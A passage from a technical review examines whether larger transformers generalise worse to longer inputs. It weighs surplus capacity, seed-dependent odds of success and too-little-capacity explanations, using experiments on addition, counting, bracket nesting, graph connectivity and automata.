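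Another of their results is evidence against the idea that a shortage of capacity forces a model to learn rules. When they trained the models on arithmetic and capital cities together, the model of width 28 could not store everything. Its accuracy fell to 95% on addition and about 88% on the capitals, but it still got none of the held-out answers right. The smallest model also lost its earlier success, and its accuracy on addition dropped to 31%.

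### When more capacity does no harm

Larger networks often do better in-distribution. Test error can follow a pattern called double descent, in which it falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Simple overparameterised models of the kind that Bombari and Mondelli analyse show this pattern. Near the peak, few solutions fit the data, and they may have to be contorted. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, some of them smoother.

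Having more solutions to choose from can therefore be an advantage. But double descent concerns in-distribution error, and Sagawa and colleagues found that average error can fall while error on a minority group rises. Double descent shows that surplus capacity is not always harmful, but it doesn't show whether surplus capacity causes failures on longer inputs.

Memorisation need not replace the general computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. A model can fit these wrong answers only by memorising them. The models learned to add first, and after about 4,000 training steps they predicted the correct answers to nearly all the corrupted sums, despite having seen only wrong answers to them. They then memorised the wrong answers, and by the end of training they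 could reproduce nearly all of them and still add new numbers with near-perfect accuracy.

Du and colleagues converted the intermediate result of each layer in the trained model into a prediction of the answer's first digit. Just before the last layer, the prediction was the correct digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it was the memorised digit almost every time, so the model was still adding and then overwriting the result. When they restored feed-forward activations from before the memorisation, the wrong answers lost most of their influence and ordinary addition hardly changed.

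Greater width let the models memorise more. A model with four layers of width 256 could store all the wrong answers, but one with eight layers of width 128 could not. Yet the models that memorised everything could still add. The researchers found the same two stages of computation in a model with half a billion parameters that they trained from scratch. These results contradict the trade-off Barron and White propose, at least for models trained on tens of thousands of examples.

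It is easier to reconcile with Sagawa and colleagues' findings. In both cases a model combines a rule with memorised exceptions. The rule is correct for the corrupted sums, where the exceptions are noise, but misleading for the birds, where the exceptions are the examples that could have corrected it. The ability to store exceptions therefore doesn't determine which rule a model applies to everything else. Du and colleagues distinguish harmless memorisation of noise from spurious correlations that hurt out-of-distribution accuracy, and they did not test their models on longer sums.

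### What the RASP-L conjecture implies about size

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain length generalisation by the task rather than the size of the model. Their conjecture concerns transformers that have trained until they are nearly perfect on their training distribution. Such a model is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
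2. A short RASP-L program expresses the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails on longer inputs.

Their experiments on a range of tasks agree with the conjecture. Models generalised well when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying sequences without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They failed on ordinary addition, parity and copying sequences with repeated symbols. Format changes that shortened the program, such as reversing the numbers in addition, improved generalisation. For finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues added a scratchpad that seems natural to people but requires a longer program, and accuracy on long inputs fell.

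Under this conjecture, size matters mainly because a model needs enough layers to run the correct program, and each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one layer. Adding more layers does not change which program is shortest. A format that shortens the correct program should therefore help models of every size, including large ones, which padding appeared to hurt in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

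The two views differ on which shortcuts a large model learns. Under the conjecture, the dangerous shortcuts are shorter than the general algorithm, so a small model could learn them too. If surplus capacity is the problem, large models must sometimes learn shortcuts that are longer than the general algorithm. A new format could also shorten a shortcut, and the conjecture would then allow for some harm, but it doesn't explain why only larger models would be harmed.

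This is a weak objection, though, because Zhou, Bradley and colleagues varied the tasks and not the size of the models. They present the conjecture as a way to predict results and don't claim that the trained weights resemble the shortest program. They also expect imperfect training and limited numerical precision to reduce accuracy somewhat on long inputs. If these problems grow with depth, a larger model could do worse even when it has learned roughly the right program.

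Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, provide evidence that a model's inductive bias affects generalisation even when its size stays the same. They replaced two fixed functions inside a transformer, the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward network, with curves learned from separate data. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. On nested modular arithmetic (sums and products that keep only the remainder after division), standard transformers fitted the training data perfectly but made mistakes on new problems. Modified transformers of the same size generalised to the new problems.

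The modified models also copied longer sequences than models with standard functions. This comparison is less fair, because Teney and colleagues tuned the curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols but trained the weights on sequences of up to 10. Their results support the claim that implicit bias determines which solution a model learns when several fit the data equally well, but not the claim that larger models learn the wrong one more often. When the researchers reduced the models' width, accuracy fell on some tasks, and it fell more sharply with the standard design.

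### What theoretical bounds say about size

Some recent theorems make precise the argument that many solutions can fit the same training data. Henry and colleagues prove that if a trained model and a model that computes the correct function agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on all inputs. This sufficient length increases with the trained model's depth. They use the smaller of two values for it. One increases linearly with depth and also increases with width. The other does not depend on width, and for inputs made up of two symbols it grows roughly with the square of the depth.

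Depth matters even in a simple task, such as answering yes or no to strings of the letters *a* and *b*. One possible rule is "answer yes if the letters form at least seven alternating blocks". A string of six or fewer letters cannot have seven blocks, so under this rule the answer for those strings is always no. Recognising *k* blocks takes about *k* layers, so a three-layer model cannot learn the seven-block rule, but a deep enough model can. If the correct rule is "always answer no", only the deeper model needs strings of seven or more letters to rule out the seven-block rule.

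The theorem covers transformers without positional encodings that compute with a fixed number of digits. For a more expressive kind of transformer, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no computable formula gives a sufficient training length for models of every size. Henry and colleagues note that the 2025 bounds by Izzo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues avoid this problem, but only for models with one or two layers.

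These worst-case bounds give a training length that is enough whichever fitting function the model learns, so they do not imply that a larger model will fail if trained on shorter inputs. In practice, training favours some fitting functions over others, and the theoretical results change once this is included.

Henry and colleagues also calculate how many training examples a model needs to do well on new inputs of the trained lengths. If the model may learn any function that fits the data, the number grows with the square of its width. If training works like their random draw of weights, the number grows only in proportion to the width, as long as the correct function stays the same. The growth is slower because many settings of a large model's weights compute the same simple function. Since the functions that fit the data are not equally likely, counting them overstates the danger of extra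 capacity. But this preference for simple functions does not reduce the sufficient training length in their theorem, which still increases with depth.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, similarly obtain a bound whose main terms depend on the complexity of the correct function. They assume that training finds a flat solution, one whose error increases little when the weights change slightly. They describe a function of bits as a combination of parities, and the bound is tighter when there are few parities and each covers few bits. This suggests that a simple task should remain easy for a large model to learn, but the theory covers only inputs of one fixed length.

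For longer inputs, Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate what share of a model's possible weight settings solves a task perfectly at length *n*. They trained one-layer models on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them at ten times that length, where guessing would score 50%:

| Task | Share of settings that work | Accuracy on long strings |
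|---|---|---|
| Return the first bit | About constant | 100% |
| Tell whether most bits are 1 | Proportional to 1 / (*n* log *n*) | 82.6% |
| Return the bit at a given position | Proportional to 1 / *n*³ | 59.6% |
| The same, with a constrained model | Proportional to 1 / *n* | 85.1% |

As the input grows from 50 bits to 500, the share for returning the bit at a given position shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 16 for the majority task. The last row supports the idea that unneeded flexibility can hurt. Zhu and Chiang found that small errors in some of the weights had larger effects at later positions. When they changed the model so that one of these errors could no longer grow with the input, accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%. But a smaller share did not always mean lower accuracy. Giving the majority model a positional encoding made the share shrink faster, yet accuracy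 did not fall. They also kept width and depth fixed, so the results cannot show whether a larger model does worse.

Henry and colleagues varied model size, training each configuration with ten seeds and keeping only the models that classified every training example correctly. Any failure on longer inputs therefore came from models that fitted the training data, as the surplus-capacity view requires. Extra width made little difference or helped. Extra heads hurt slightly on two families of tasks and helped considerably on a third.

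Extra depth sometimes helped as well, but it substantially reduced length generalisation when the task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. One layer was enough to learn that task in their experiments, so the additional layers were surplus capacity. This result resembles the drop that Cho and colleagues saw at six layers, on a different task and without positional encodings. It is better evidence for the surplus-capacity view than Barron and White's experiment, because it involves longer inputs and several seeds. But depth helped on other tasks, which suggests that the harm also depends on the task.

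## The view that size changes the odds of success

Mixed results like those of Henry and colleagues are hard to interpret because models of the same size can differ widely between seeds. If the runs at each size fall into two groups, successes that do well on long inputs and failures that do badly, a larger size might only change how often training produces a success. A researcher who trains a few models of each size could then mistake a change in the odds for a change in what the models can do.

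### Four model sizes and many seeds

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models of four sizes on addition, using reversed sums with index hints. Model size had an inconsistent effect, and the random seed had a large one.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 5 million | 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 25 million | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| 268 million | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |

The two largest models were compared using four approaches to position: no positional encoding, RoPE, FIRE and KerpleLog, which lowers the attention score between two tokens as the logarithm of their distance grows. After training on sums of up to 10 or 20 digits, the 268-million-parameter model did slightly better with all four. After training on up to 30 or 40 digits, it did better with RoPE and KerpleLog but worse with FIRE and with no encoding.

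Results were even less regular for the smaller models, which Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested with FIRE. Trained on up to 40 digits, the 5-million-parameter model got 80% of 100-digit sums right and beat the 268-million-parameter model. The 2-million-parameter model got worse as the sums got longer, perhaps because it lacked capacity. But when trained on up to 10 digits, it beat both the 5-million and 25-million-parameter models. The researchers concluded that size has only a minor effect on length generalisation.

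The random seed mattered much more than model size. Ten 25-million-parameter models using FIRE position encodings trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten had a training loss near zero after 10,000 steps and solved new sums of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. Another test combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. The data order also made a large difference, though some starting weights did well with every order. The larger model's results varied at least as much.

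*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar instability on reversed addition. The models trained on adding numbers of up to 16 digits and on two easier versions of the task with numbers of up to 32 digits, one without carries and one with only the carries. Across five seeds with identical data, only some models could add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, and their accuracy at those lengths fluctuated during training. A comparison between models can therefore also depend on when training stops.

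Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported the best of five runs at each size, which can hide a change in the odds of success. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the best of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. That is 99% when *p* is 60% and still 83% when *p* is 30%, so halving *p* would usually leave the best run looking just as good. Best-of-five results can also differ when the odds are the same. If two sizes both succeed 30% of the time, there is a 28% chance that only one of them succeeds at least once in five runs. The zigzag from 2 million to 268 million parameters could therefore be partly luck, and their conclusion that size matters little could also be wrong.

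### A mean that falls while the successful runs improve

Suppose a larger model succeeds less often than a smaller one, but is slightly more accurate when it succeeds. For simplicity, assume that all successful runs of models of the same size have the same accuracy.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a successful run | 90% | 95% |
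| Accuracy of a failed run | 5% | 5% |
| Mean of all runs | 73% | 41% |
| Median of all runs | 90% | 5% |

The smaller model's mean is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73, and the larger model's is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 5 = 41. If only the success rate had fallen, the mean would have dropped to 39, so the higher scores of the successful runs add back only 2 points. The median exaggerates the difference because it drops from the successful runs' score to the failed runs' score once more than half of the runs fail. Comparing the best of ten runs hides the difference, because ten runs of the larger model include at least one success 99% of the time, so the larger model nearly always looks better.

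Small samples make the odds hard to estimate. Four successes in eight runs are compatible with any success rate from about 16% to 84%. A researcher would need about 80 runs at each model size to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% at the usual significance level.

The near-perfect best runs of Cho and colleagues' six-layer models fit the idea that depth changed the odds, but the median of 68.3% doesn't show whether the runs formed two groups. The median of eight runs is the average of the middle two, so 68.3% could come from eight mediocre runs or from middle runs at about 40% and 97%. The scattered results of their follow-up study also fit the idea that success in each run depended partly on chance.

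### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the odds of success directly in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* in the 2026 version). They trained each model shape with 200 seeds on addition and 250 on counting from one number to another. All the models used RoPE. The addition models trained on reversed sums of up to 35 digits with index hints and were tested on 40-digit sums. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce 60 in the test.

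Unlike Zhou, Alon and colleagues, they varied width and depth separately. For addition, they held the depth at six layers and raised the width from 64 to 768, then held the width at 512 and raised the depth from one layer to twelve. The largest of these models has about 42 million weights in its layers.

At many sizes, the addition models formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on 40-digit sums and one with low accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs, which the researchers defined as those above 20% accuracy, rose mostly gradually, and the successful runs became more accurate. The most common outcome, however, changed suddenly from failure to success, because a rise in the chance of success from 45% to 55% is enough to change it.

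A single run is likely to show the most common outcome, which may be why some abilities seem to appear abruptly at a certain model size. On a counting task, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found one seed whose accuracy jumped as the models grew and another whose accuracy rose almost in a straight line. Neither describes the effect of size well because, as they point out, the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

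No run succeeded below a minimum size. Highly successful addition models appeared suddenly once models with a width of 512 had three layers, or once six-layer models had two heads (a width of 128). These have about 9.4 million and 1.2 million weights in their layers, respectively, so the minimum is not a fixed number of parameters. Most runs just above the minimum still failed, so someone who trained only one model of that size would probably conclude, wrongly, that models of that size can't do the task.

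Exact-match accuracy could create such clusters by magnifying small differences in per-digit accuracy. The researchers therefore also recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token in each answer. This measure has no threshold, but the results still formed two clusters, most clearly on addition.

Increasing model size did not visibly hurt addition in these experiments. This agrees with Zhou, Alon and colleagues' finding that a larger model did better with RoPE, but the experiments don't show what happens with FIRE, position coupling or no positional encoding. The test was also mild, going only five digits beyond the training length, whereas Cho and colleagues went from 30 digits to 200.

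### Counting gets worse with width, then better

The counting task gave a different result. With depth fixed at four layers, mean accuracy on sequences of 60 fell and then rose again as the models got wider. But mean accuracy among successful runs, here those above 50% accuracy, kept rising with width. The U-shaped curve in overall mean accuracy came from changes in the success rate, as in the example above. At the largest widths, the cluster of failed runs disappeared.

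Extra depth, unlike extra width, did not lower the odds of success on counting. One-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, despite near-perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. With four heads, adding more layers made success more likely and successful runs more accurate. Runs split most clearly into successes and failures with two layers, where 25% failed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues call that failure rate low even for their most clearly divided setting, so extra width probably lowered the odds of success only moderately.

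The rising mean of successful runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that gets worse can fall below the 50% cut-off and drop out of the group. Suppose three runs with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 60% fall to 94%, 89% and 45%. Every run is worse, but the mean of those above 50% rises from 81.7% to 91.5%. This matters little when the clusters of successful and failed runs are far apart. But the failures were more spread out on counting than on addition, so some of the improvement on counting could be an artefact of the cut-off.

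The counting result clearly shows a larger model doing worse on a simple algorithmic task, and it is based on far more runs than the six-layer result of Cho and colleagues. But the effect is different, because the harm came from extra width, while extra layers helped, and widening the model further removed the harm. If surplus capacity caused the failures, one would expect the widest models to fail most often.

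### Depth and the choice between two rules

Other studies have found that extra depth can lower the odds of success, though on language tasks rather than long inputs. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models with two to ten layers to turn statements into questions. In every training example, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "The dog will chase the cat that can climb" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can climb?" The rules gave different results on the test sentences. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark will sleep?"

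The researchers trained ten seeds at each depth and counted how many eventually got more than 80% of the test sentences right. Most did at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. A second task, choosing the correct form of a verb, gave the same pattern. The researchers kept width and the number of heads fixed, so depth was responsible for the differences. But these models often generalised only long after mastering the training distribution (a delay known as grokking), and training stopped at 300,000 steps, so some of the deep models may have needed longer.

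Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give exact counts for a simpler choice between two rules. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, a model could do this by checking that the brackets were properly nested, or just by checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets. The test strings had as many opening as closing brackets but were not properly nested, such as "))((".

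| Layers | Runs | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

A model that accepts every test string is counting, while one that rejects them is checking the nesting. One-layer models never learned to check the nesting. Two-layer models nearly always favoured checking the nesting over counting, and only 2% accepted more than 80% of the test strings. Among the three-layer models, 20 of the 90 accepted more than 90%. The difference between the two-layer and three-layer models is far too large to be due to chance.

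The third layer therefore made the simpler rule much more common without making the best runs noticeably worse, as the odds view predicts. Whether this was harmful depends partly on how harm is defined, because counting and nesting were equally correct on the training data. The effect also depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and pushed two-layer models towards nesting but three-layer models towards counting. The number of heads made no significant difference, but Li and colleagues split the same width among them, so adding heads did not add parameters.

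The random seed affected accuracy at every depth. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could shift a model's accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 points. Starting weights can also determine which of two sorting algorithms a two-layer transformer learns, as Gatmiry, Henry and Su (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*.

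### Larger models that succeed more reliably

In language models, greater size has more often improved the odds of success. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Because training such models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights 20 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions.

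When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one that still failed at the format and one that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 20 copies beat guessing. All 20 copies of the larger model beat guessing with only 10% exam questions, so extra size had much the same effect as extra data.

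The comparison somewhat favours the larger model, which trained for five passes over the data while the smaller one trained for two. The researchers chose these numbers so that both models would converge. The comparison also provides little evidence about surplus capacity, because the smaller model probably had too little capacity for everything in the mixture, and the test questions were not longer versions of the training questions.

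In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models trained from scratch. They examined ten seeds of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

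The ability appeared when certain heads began to attend to the right tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model, it could do the task before it would normally have learned to. They suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so having more heads makes success more likely. If each head had a 10% chance, at least one of eight heads would succeed 57% of the time, and at least one of sixteen would succeed 81% of the time.

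*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect of width in small networks without attention, which had to learn the parity of a few relevant bits in a longer string. Across widths from 10 to 100,000 units, wider networks succeeded more often and could learn from less data.

### A lower success rate still needs a cause

In the Pythia and parity experiments, failed runs never find a solution. In the addition and counting experiments, the models in failed runs fitted the training data and did well on new inputs of the trained lengths, but their solutions did not work on longer inputs. Those solutions may have been shortcuts or imprecise versions of the general algorithm. Either way, the models had not simply run out of time to learn the task, so more chances to find a solution would not necessarily help them find one that works on longer inputs.

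In a simple model of the search, where training keeps whichever solution it finds first, adding heads changes the odds only if the general algorithm and the shortcut need different numbers of heads. Suppose each needs one head. Doubling the number of heads then doubles the chances of finding each, so the transformer learns faster but the odds stay the same. Now suppose one solution needs one head and the other needs two. Going from four heads to sixteen multiplies the chances of finding the one-head solution by 4, but it multiplies the chances of finding the two-head solution by 20, because the number of possible pairs rises from 6 to 120.

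If the two solutions are equally likely with four heads, and only the shortcut needs a pair of heads, the general algorithm's chance falls from 50% to 17% with sixteen heads. If only the general algorithm needs a pair, its chance rises to 83%. Real training is much more complicated, but the example shows how size could lower the odds of success on one task and raise them on another. The first case is a version of the surplus-capacity view, because a larger model has more ways to build a shortcut that needs more parts.

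The odds view describes how results vary between runs, and surplus capacity is one possible reason why the share of failures would grow with size. The two views therefore conflict only over the successful runs. If extra capacity made every large model somewhat worse, the best runs would decline along with the average. The near-perfect six-layer runs and the counting results suggest that a decline across all runs is not the main problem.

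Extra layers could also lower the odds of success even when the model learns no shortcut. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. Deeper models had a higher training loss than a one-layer model, so they were worse at learning the task itself. The researchers think that stacking attention layers makes it harder to express such a simple pattern directly. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute failures on long inputs to the learning process when a model can express the correct solution. This does not explain which part of that process goes wrong more often in a larger model.

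Lower odds of success mean more training runs to get a working model. At the success rates in the earlier example, one success takes 1.25 runs on average with the smaller model and 2.5 with the larger one, and each run of the larger model is also more expensive. A researcher who trains several models to keep the best also needs a way to recognise it. All the runs look alike on inputs of the trained lengths, so the researcher needs longer problems with known answers, or some other sign. Li and colleagues found such a sign for their bracket task in the attention patterns on strings like those used in training. Of the two- and three-layer models that had a head tracking the nesting, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings, but about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

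## The view that shortcuts come from too little capacity for the training data

A model can also learn a shortcut because it is too small. If the training data include problems that it cannot solve by the general algorithm, training rewards it for guessing their answers, and the guessing rule can then cause errors on problems that it could have solved by the algorithm. On this view, more depth should make shortcuts rarer, whereas on the surplus-capacity view it should make them more common once a model has enough layers for its task. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that too little capacity causes shortcuts, using a graph task instead of arithmetic.

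### How many steps a model can follow in a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest such path. For each node, the model receives a list containing that node and its neighbours. It must predict whether each pair of nodes is connected.

Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer that has attention but no feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the earlier information instead of adding it, which makes the computation easier to trace. With suitable weights, in each layer, every node attends to all nodes whose lists overlap with its own and copies their lists.

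Two layers are enough for a chain of ten nodes, numbered 1 to 10:

1. At the start, node 1 has the list {1, 2} and node 3 has {2, 3, 4}. The lists overlap at 2, so in the first layer node 1 copies node 3's list and now reaches node 4.
2. Every other node has also extended its list to a distance of three, so node 7 now has {4, …, 10}. This overlaps with node 1's list at 4. In the second layer, node 1 copies it and reaches node 10, which is nine steps away.

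If the chain had an eleventh node, the node closest to node 1 with 11 in its list after the first layer would be node 8, whose list is {5, …, 11}. That list does not overlap with node 1's list, {1, …, 4}, so the model would fail to detect that the two ends are connected.

Each layer triples the distance. If each node's list covers the nodes within *m* steps, the lists of two nodes up to 2*m* steps apart can overlap, and the second node's list reaches another *m* steps. In matrix form, *A* is the table with a 1 wherever two nodes are the same or share an edge, and the entry of *A*^*m* for two nodes is positive exactly when they are within *m* steps of each other. A layer multiplies three copies of *A*^*m* to get *A*^(3*m*), so *L* layers reach a distance of 3^*L*.

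Ye and colleagues also prove that, for large enough graphs, no other non-negative weights do better. If some layer links two unconnected nodes in any graph, they can build a graph on which the model makes the same mistake and which also contains a path of length 3^*L* + 1. If no layer ever makes such a mistake, the distance over which the model can link nodes grows at most threefold per layer, so it fails to link the two ends of a path of that length. In experiments without the restriction on the weights, trained two-layer and three-layer models were over 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively, and unreliable beyond. A standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9.

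### Following edges and counting neighbours

The names of the nodes don't matter, so a good solution should treat them all alike. Ye and colleagues prove that weights with this symmetry are a sum of two parts. One part compares which nodes are on two lists, and the other uses only the lengths of the lists. In the first layer, for example, the weights that compare the lists of neighbours give nodes *i* and *j* the attention score

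*a* × (number of nodes on both lists) + *b* × (length of *i*'s list) × (length of *j*'s list).

The *a* part carries out the algorithm above. The *b* part is a shortcut, because it treats nodes with many neighbours as connected. This often works in random graphs, where well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node is a neighbour of every other). Two nodes in different cliques have lists that share no nodes, but each list has length 10, so the product of the lengths is 100. In the random 20-node graphs of the main experiment, the average list has about 2.5 nodes, so the product is about 6.

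Graphs beyond the model's limit strengthen the shortcut. In the chain of eleven nodes, the correct answer for the two ends is "connected", but a two-layer model's algorithmic part gives that pair a score of zero, however large *a* is, so only a larger *b* can raise the score. A larger *b* also raises the scores of unconnected pairs, so graphs with several separate components push *b* back down. According to the analysis, the algorithmic part and the shortcut both grow at first, because both help with easy pairs. The shortcut then disappears if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones, and persists if too many training pairs are beyond the model's limit. In a one-layer model, the first phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps.

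The proof assumes non-negative weights that already have the symmetric form, though unrestricted models approached that form in training. Its clearest case is a graph in which all the nodes are connected. Such graphs are very rare in the main experiment, where an average of about four of the 20 nodes have no edges. The push towards the shortcut must therefore come mostly from long paths in graphs with several parts, where the reward and penalty compete within the same graph.

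### Removing the graphs that are out of reach

In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers of width 512 on a billion random 20-node graphs, using each graph only once. The models got nearly every new random graph entirely right, but their exact-match accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. A lack of expressive power cannot explain these failures, because the longest distance is nine in the chains and one in the cliques.

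The researchers then trained the same architecture only on random graphs with no distance above nine. The model generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. This is good evidence for the shortage view, since only the data changed. Familiarity can't explain the improvement on chains, because the change removed the training graphs with the longest paths.

Training data can also be too easy, as Ye and colleagues found in experiments on one-layer simplified models, which have a limit of three. They varied the longest distance in the training graphs and tested the models on pairs of chains.

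| Longest distance in training | Result on two chains |
|---|---|
| 2 (below the limit) | Solved short chains but failed on longer ones |
| 3 (at the limit) | Did fairly well on both |
| 4 (above the limit) | Struggled on both |

It is unclear how many graphs beyond the limit a model can tolerate. One-layer models tolerated a small share, and still made perfect predictions on the chains when the algorithmic part made up at least about 90% of the weights (measured by their squares). The standard two-layer models failed even though graphs beyond their limit were probably uncommon, given that the models got nearly all the random graphs right. Such graphs could have been more common if the shortcut happened to predict the distant pairs well.

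All of these tests use graphs with the same number of nodes as in training. They measure performance on unusual inputs more than on longer ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about length generalisation.

### Why more layers did not repair the models

Ye and colleagues report that standard models with more layers still failed on both chains and cliques when trained on the unrestricted data. According to the theory, adding a third layer should have been an alternative to removing the difficult graphs. The longest possible distance in a 20-node graph is 19, and three layers can handle distances up to 27, so every training graph would be within the limit and the algorithmic part should dominate.

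Too little capacity explains why the two-layer models failed, but not why the deeper ones did. Ye and colleagues point out that training also needs graphs with distances at the model's limit, and no 20-node graph has a distance of 27. The deeper models would then have failed because they had too much capacity for the data, like the one-layer models trained on distances up to two.

That explanation is incomplete too. The one-layer models still solved chains as long as those in their training data, and failed only on longer ones. Two chains of ten need nine steps, which is within the range of the unrestricted random graphs. Two cliques need only one, so a surplus of unused steps does not explain why a deep model gets them wrong. Deeper standard models may have learned the degree shortcut because it is easy to find and fits most random graphs, and further training may then have done little to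 remove it. Ye and colleagues do not report how much these models' weights relied on node degrees, or whether deeper models also recovered when trained on the restricted data.

More capacity did not reliably help in other graph experiments either. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that transformers can learn to search a graph given the right training data, and that each layer extends the set of nodes reachable from every node, much as in Ye and colleagues' construction. But the models had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and extra parameters did not solve this. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer models on pairs of nodes from a single fixed graph. Greater width helped when the graph was a grid, but did not help comparably when it was a set of ten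 separate chains.

Models can also memorise when a problem is too hard for them. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers had to plan a route through a graph. They first learned to name any neighbour of the starting node, and some then suddenly learned the full strategy. In the others, training loss kept falling while loss on new graphs rose, which suggests that they were memorising the training graphs.

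### Replacing many steps with a few layers

Liu and colleagues studied a more general shortage, in which a task has many more steps than the model has layers. The task was to imitate an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with every input symbol. A model that does this one step at a time needs a layer for every symbol, so a 16-layer model needs a parallel method to follow 100 symbols.

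Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut always exists. Each symbol stands for a rule that gives the next state for each current state, and two such rules combine into one. After the first layer, every position holds the combined rule for the last two symbols. After the second, it holds the rule for the last four, and the number doubles with each further layer. Seven layers cover 128 symbols, enough for an input of 100.

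Many automata need even fewer layers. Solvable automata break down into counters and simple memory units, and a transformer can simulate them with a depth that does not grow with input length, although in this construction the width of the feed-forward network does. Tracking a position as it moves left and right along a corridor with walls takes only two layers, however long the corridor is. Tracking five objects as they swap places is not solvable, and would need more layers for longer inputs unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

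Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols, with 20 runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of correct states on new sequences of the same length, for the best and median runs.

| Task | 4 layers | 10 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (best / median) | 100 / 80.9 | 100 / 94.5 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Three parities at once (best / median) | 97.9 / 60.7 | 100 / 59.0 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
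| Order of five objects (best / median) | 19.7 / 16.5 | 94.8 / 59.0 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Depth helped most on the task that needs it most in theory. It also made success on parity more likely, although the best four-layer run was already perfect. The exception was tracking three parities at once, where even the best of 20 runs got worse between 10 and 16 layers. Liu and colleagues attribute such dips to unstable training. The models did badly on sequences like those in training, so the problem here was failing to learn the task rather than learning a shortcut that fitted the data.

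The parallel solutions often failed on inputs unlike the training data. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer models on strings of 40 bits, half of them 1s on average. Accuracy fell on strings of the same length with far more or far fewer 1s, and dropped sharply on longer strings. This fits the suspicion that the models count the 1s and handle only the totals common in training correctly. A random 80-bit string contains about forty 1s, a total that almost never occurs in the 40-bit training strings. Unfamiliar positions also contributed to the errors on longer strings, but randomly shifting the positions during training only partly solved the problem.

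To make the models work step by step, the researchers added a scratchpad that records the current state after every symbol. Each new state then depends only on the previous state and the next symbol, so the models no longer have too few layers. The scratchpad alone did not improve length generalisation. A model can ignore the recorded states and go on counting. The models stayed perfectly accurate on up to 128 bits and on every proportion of 1s tried only when the researchers also added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens.

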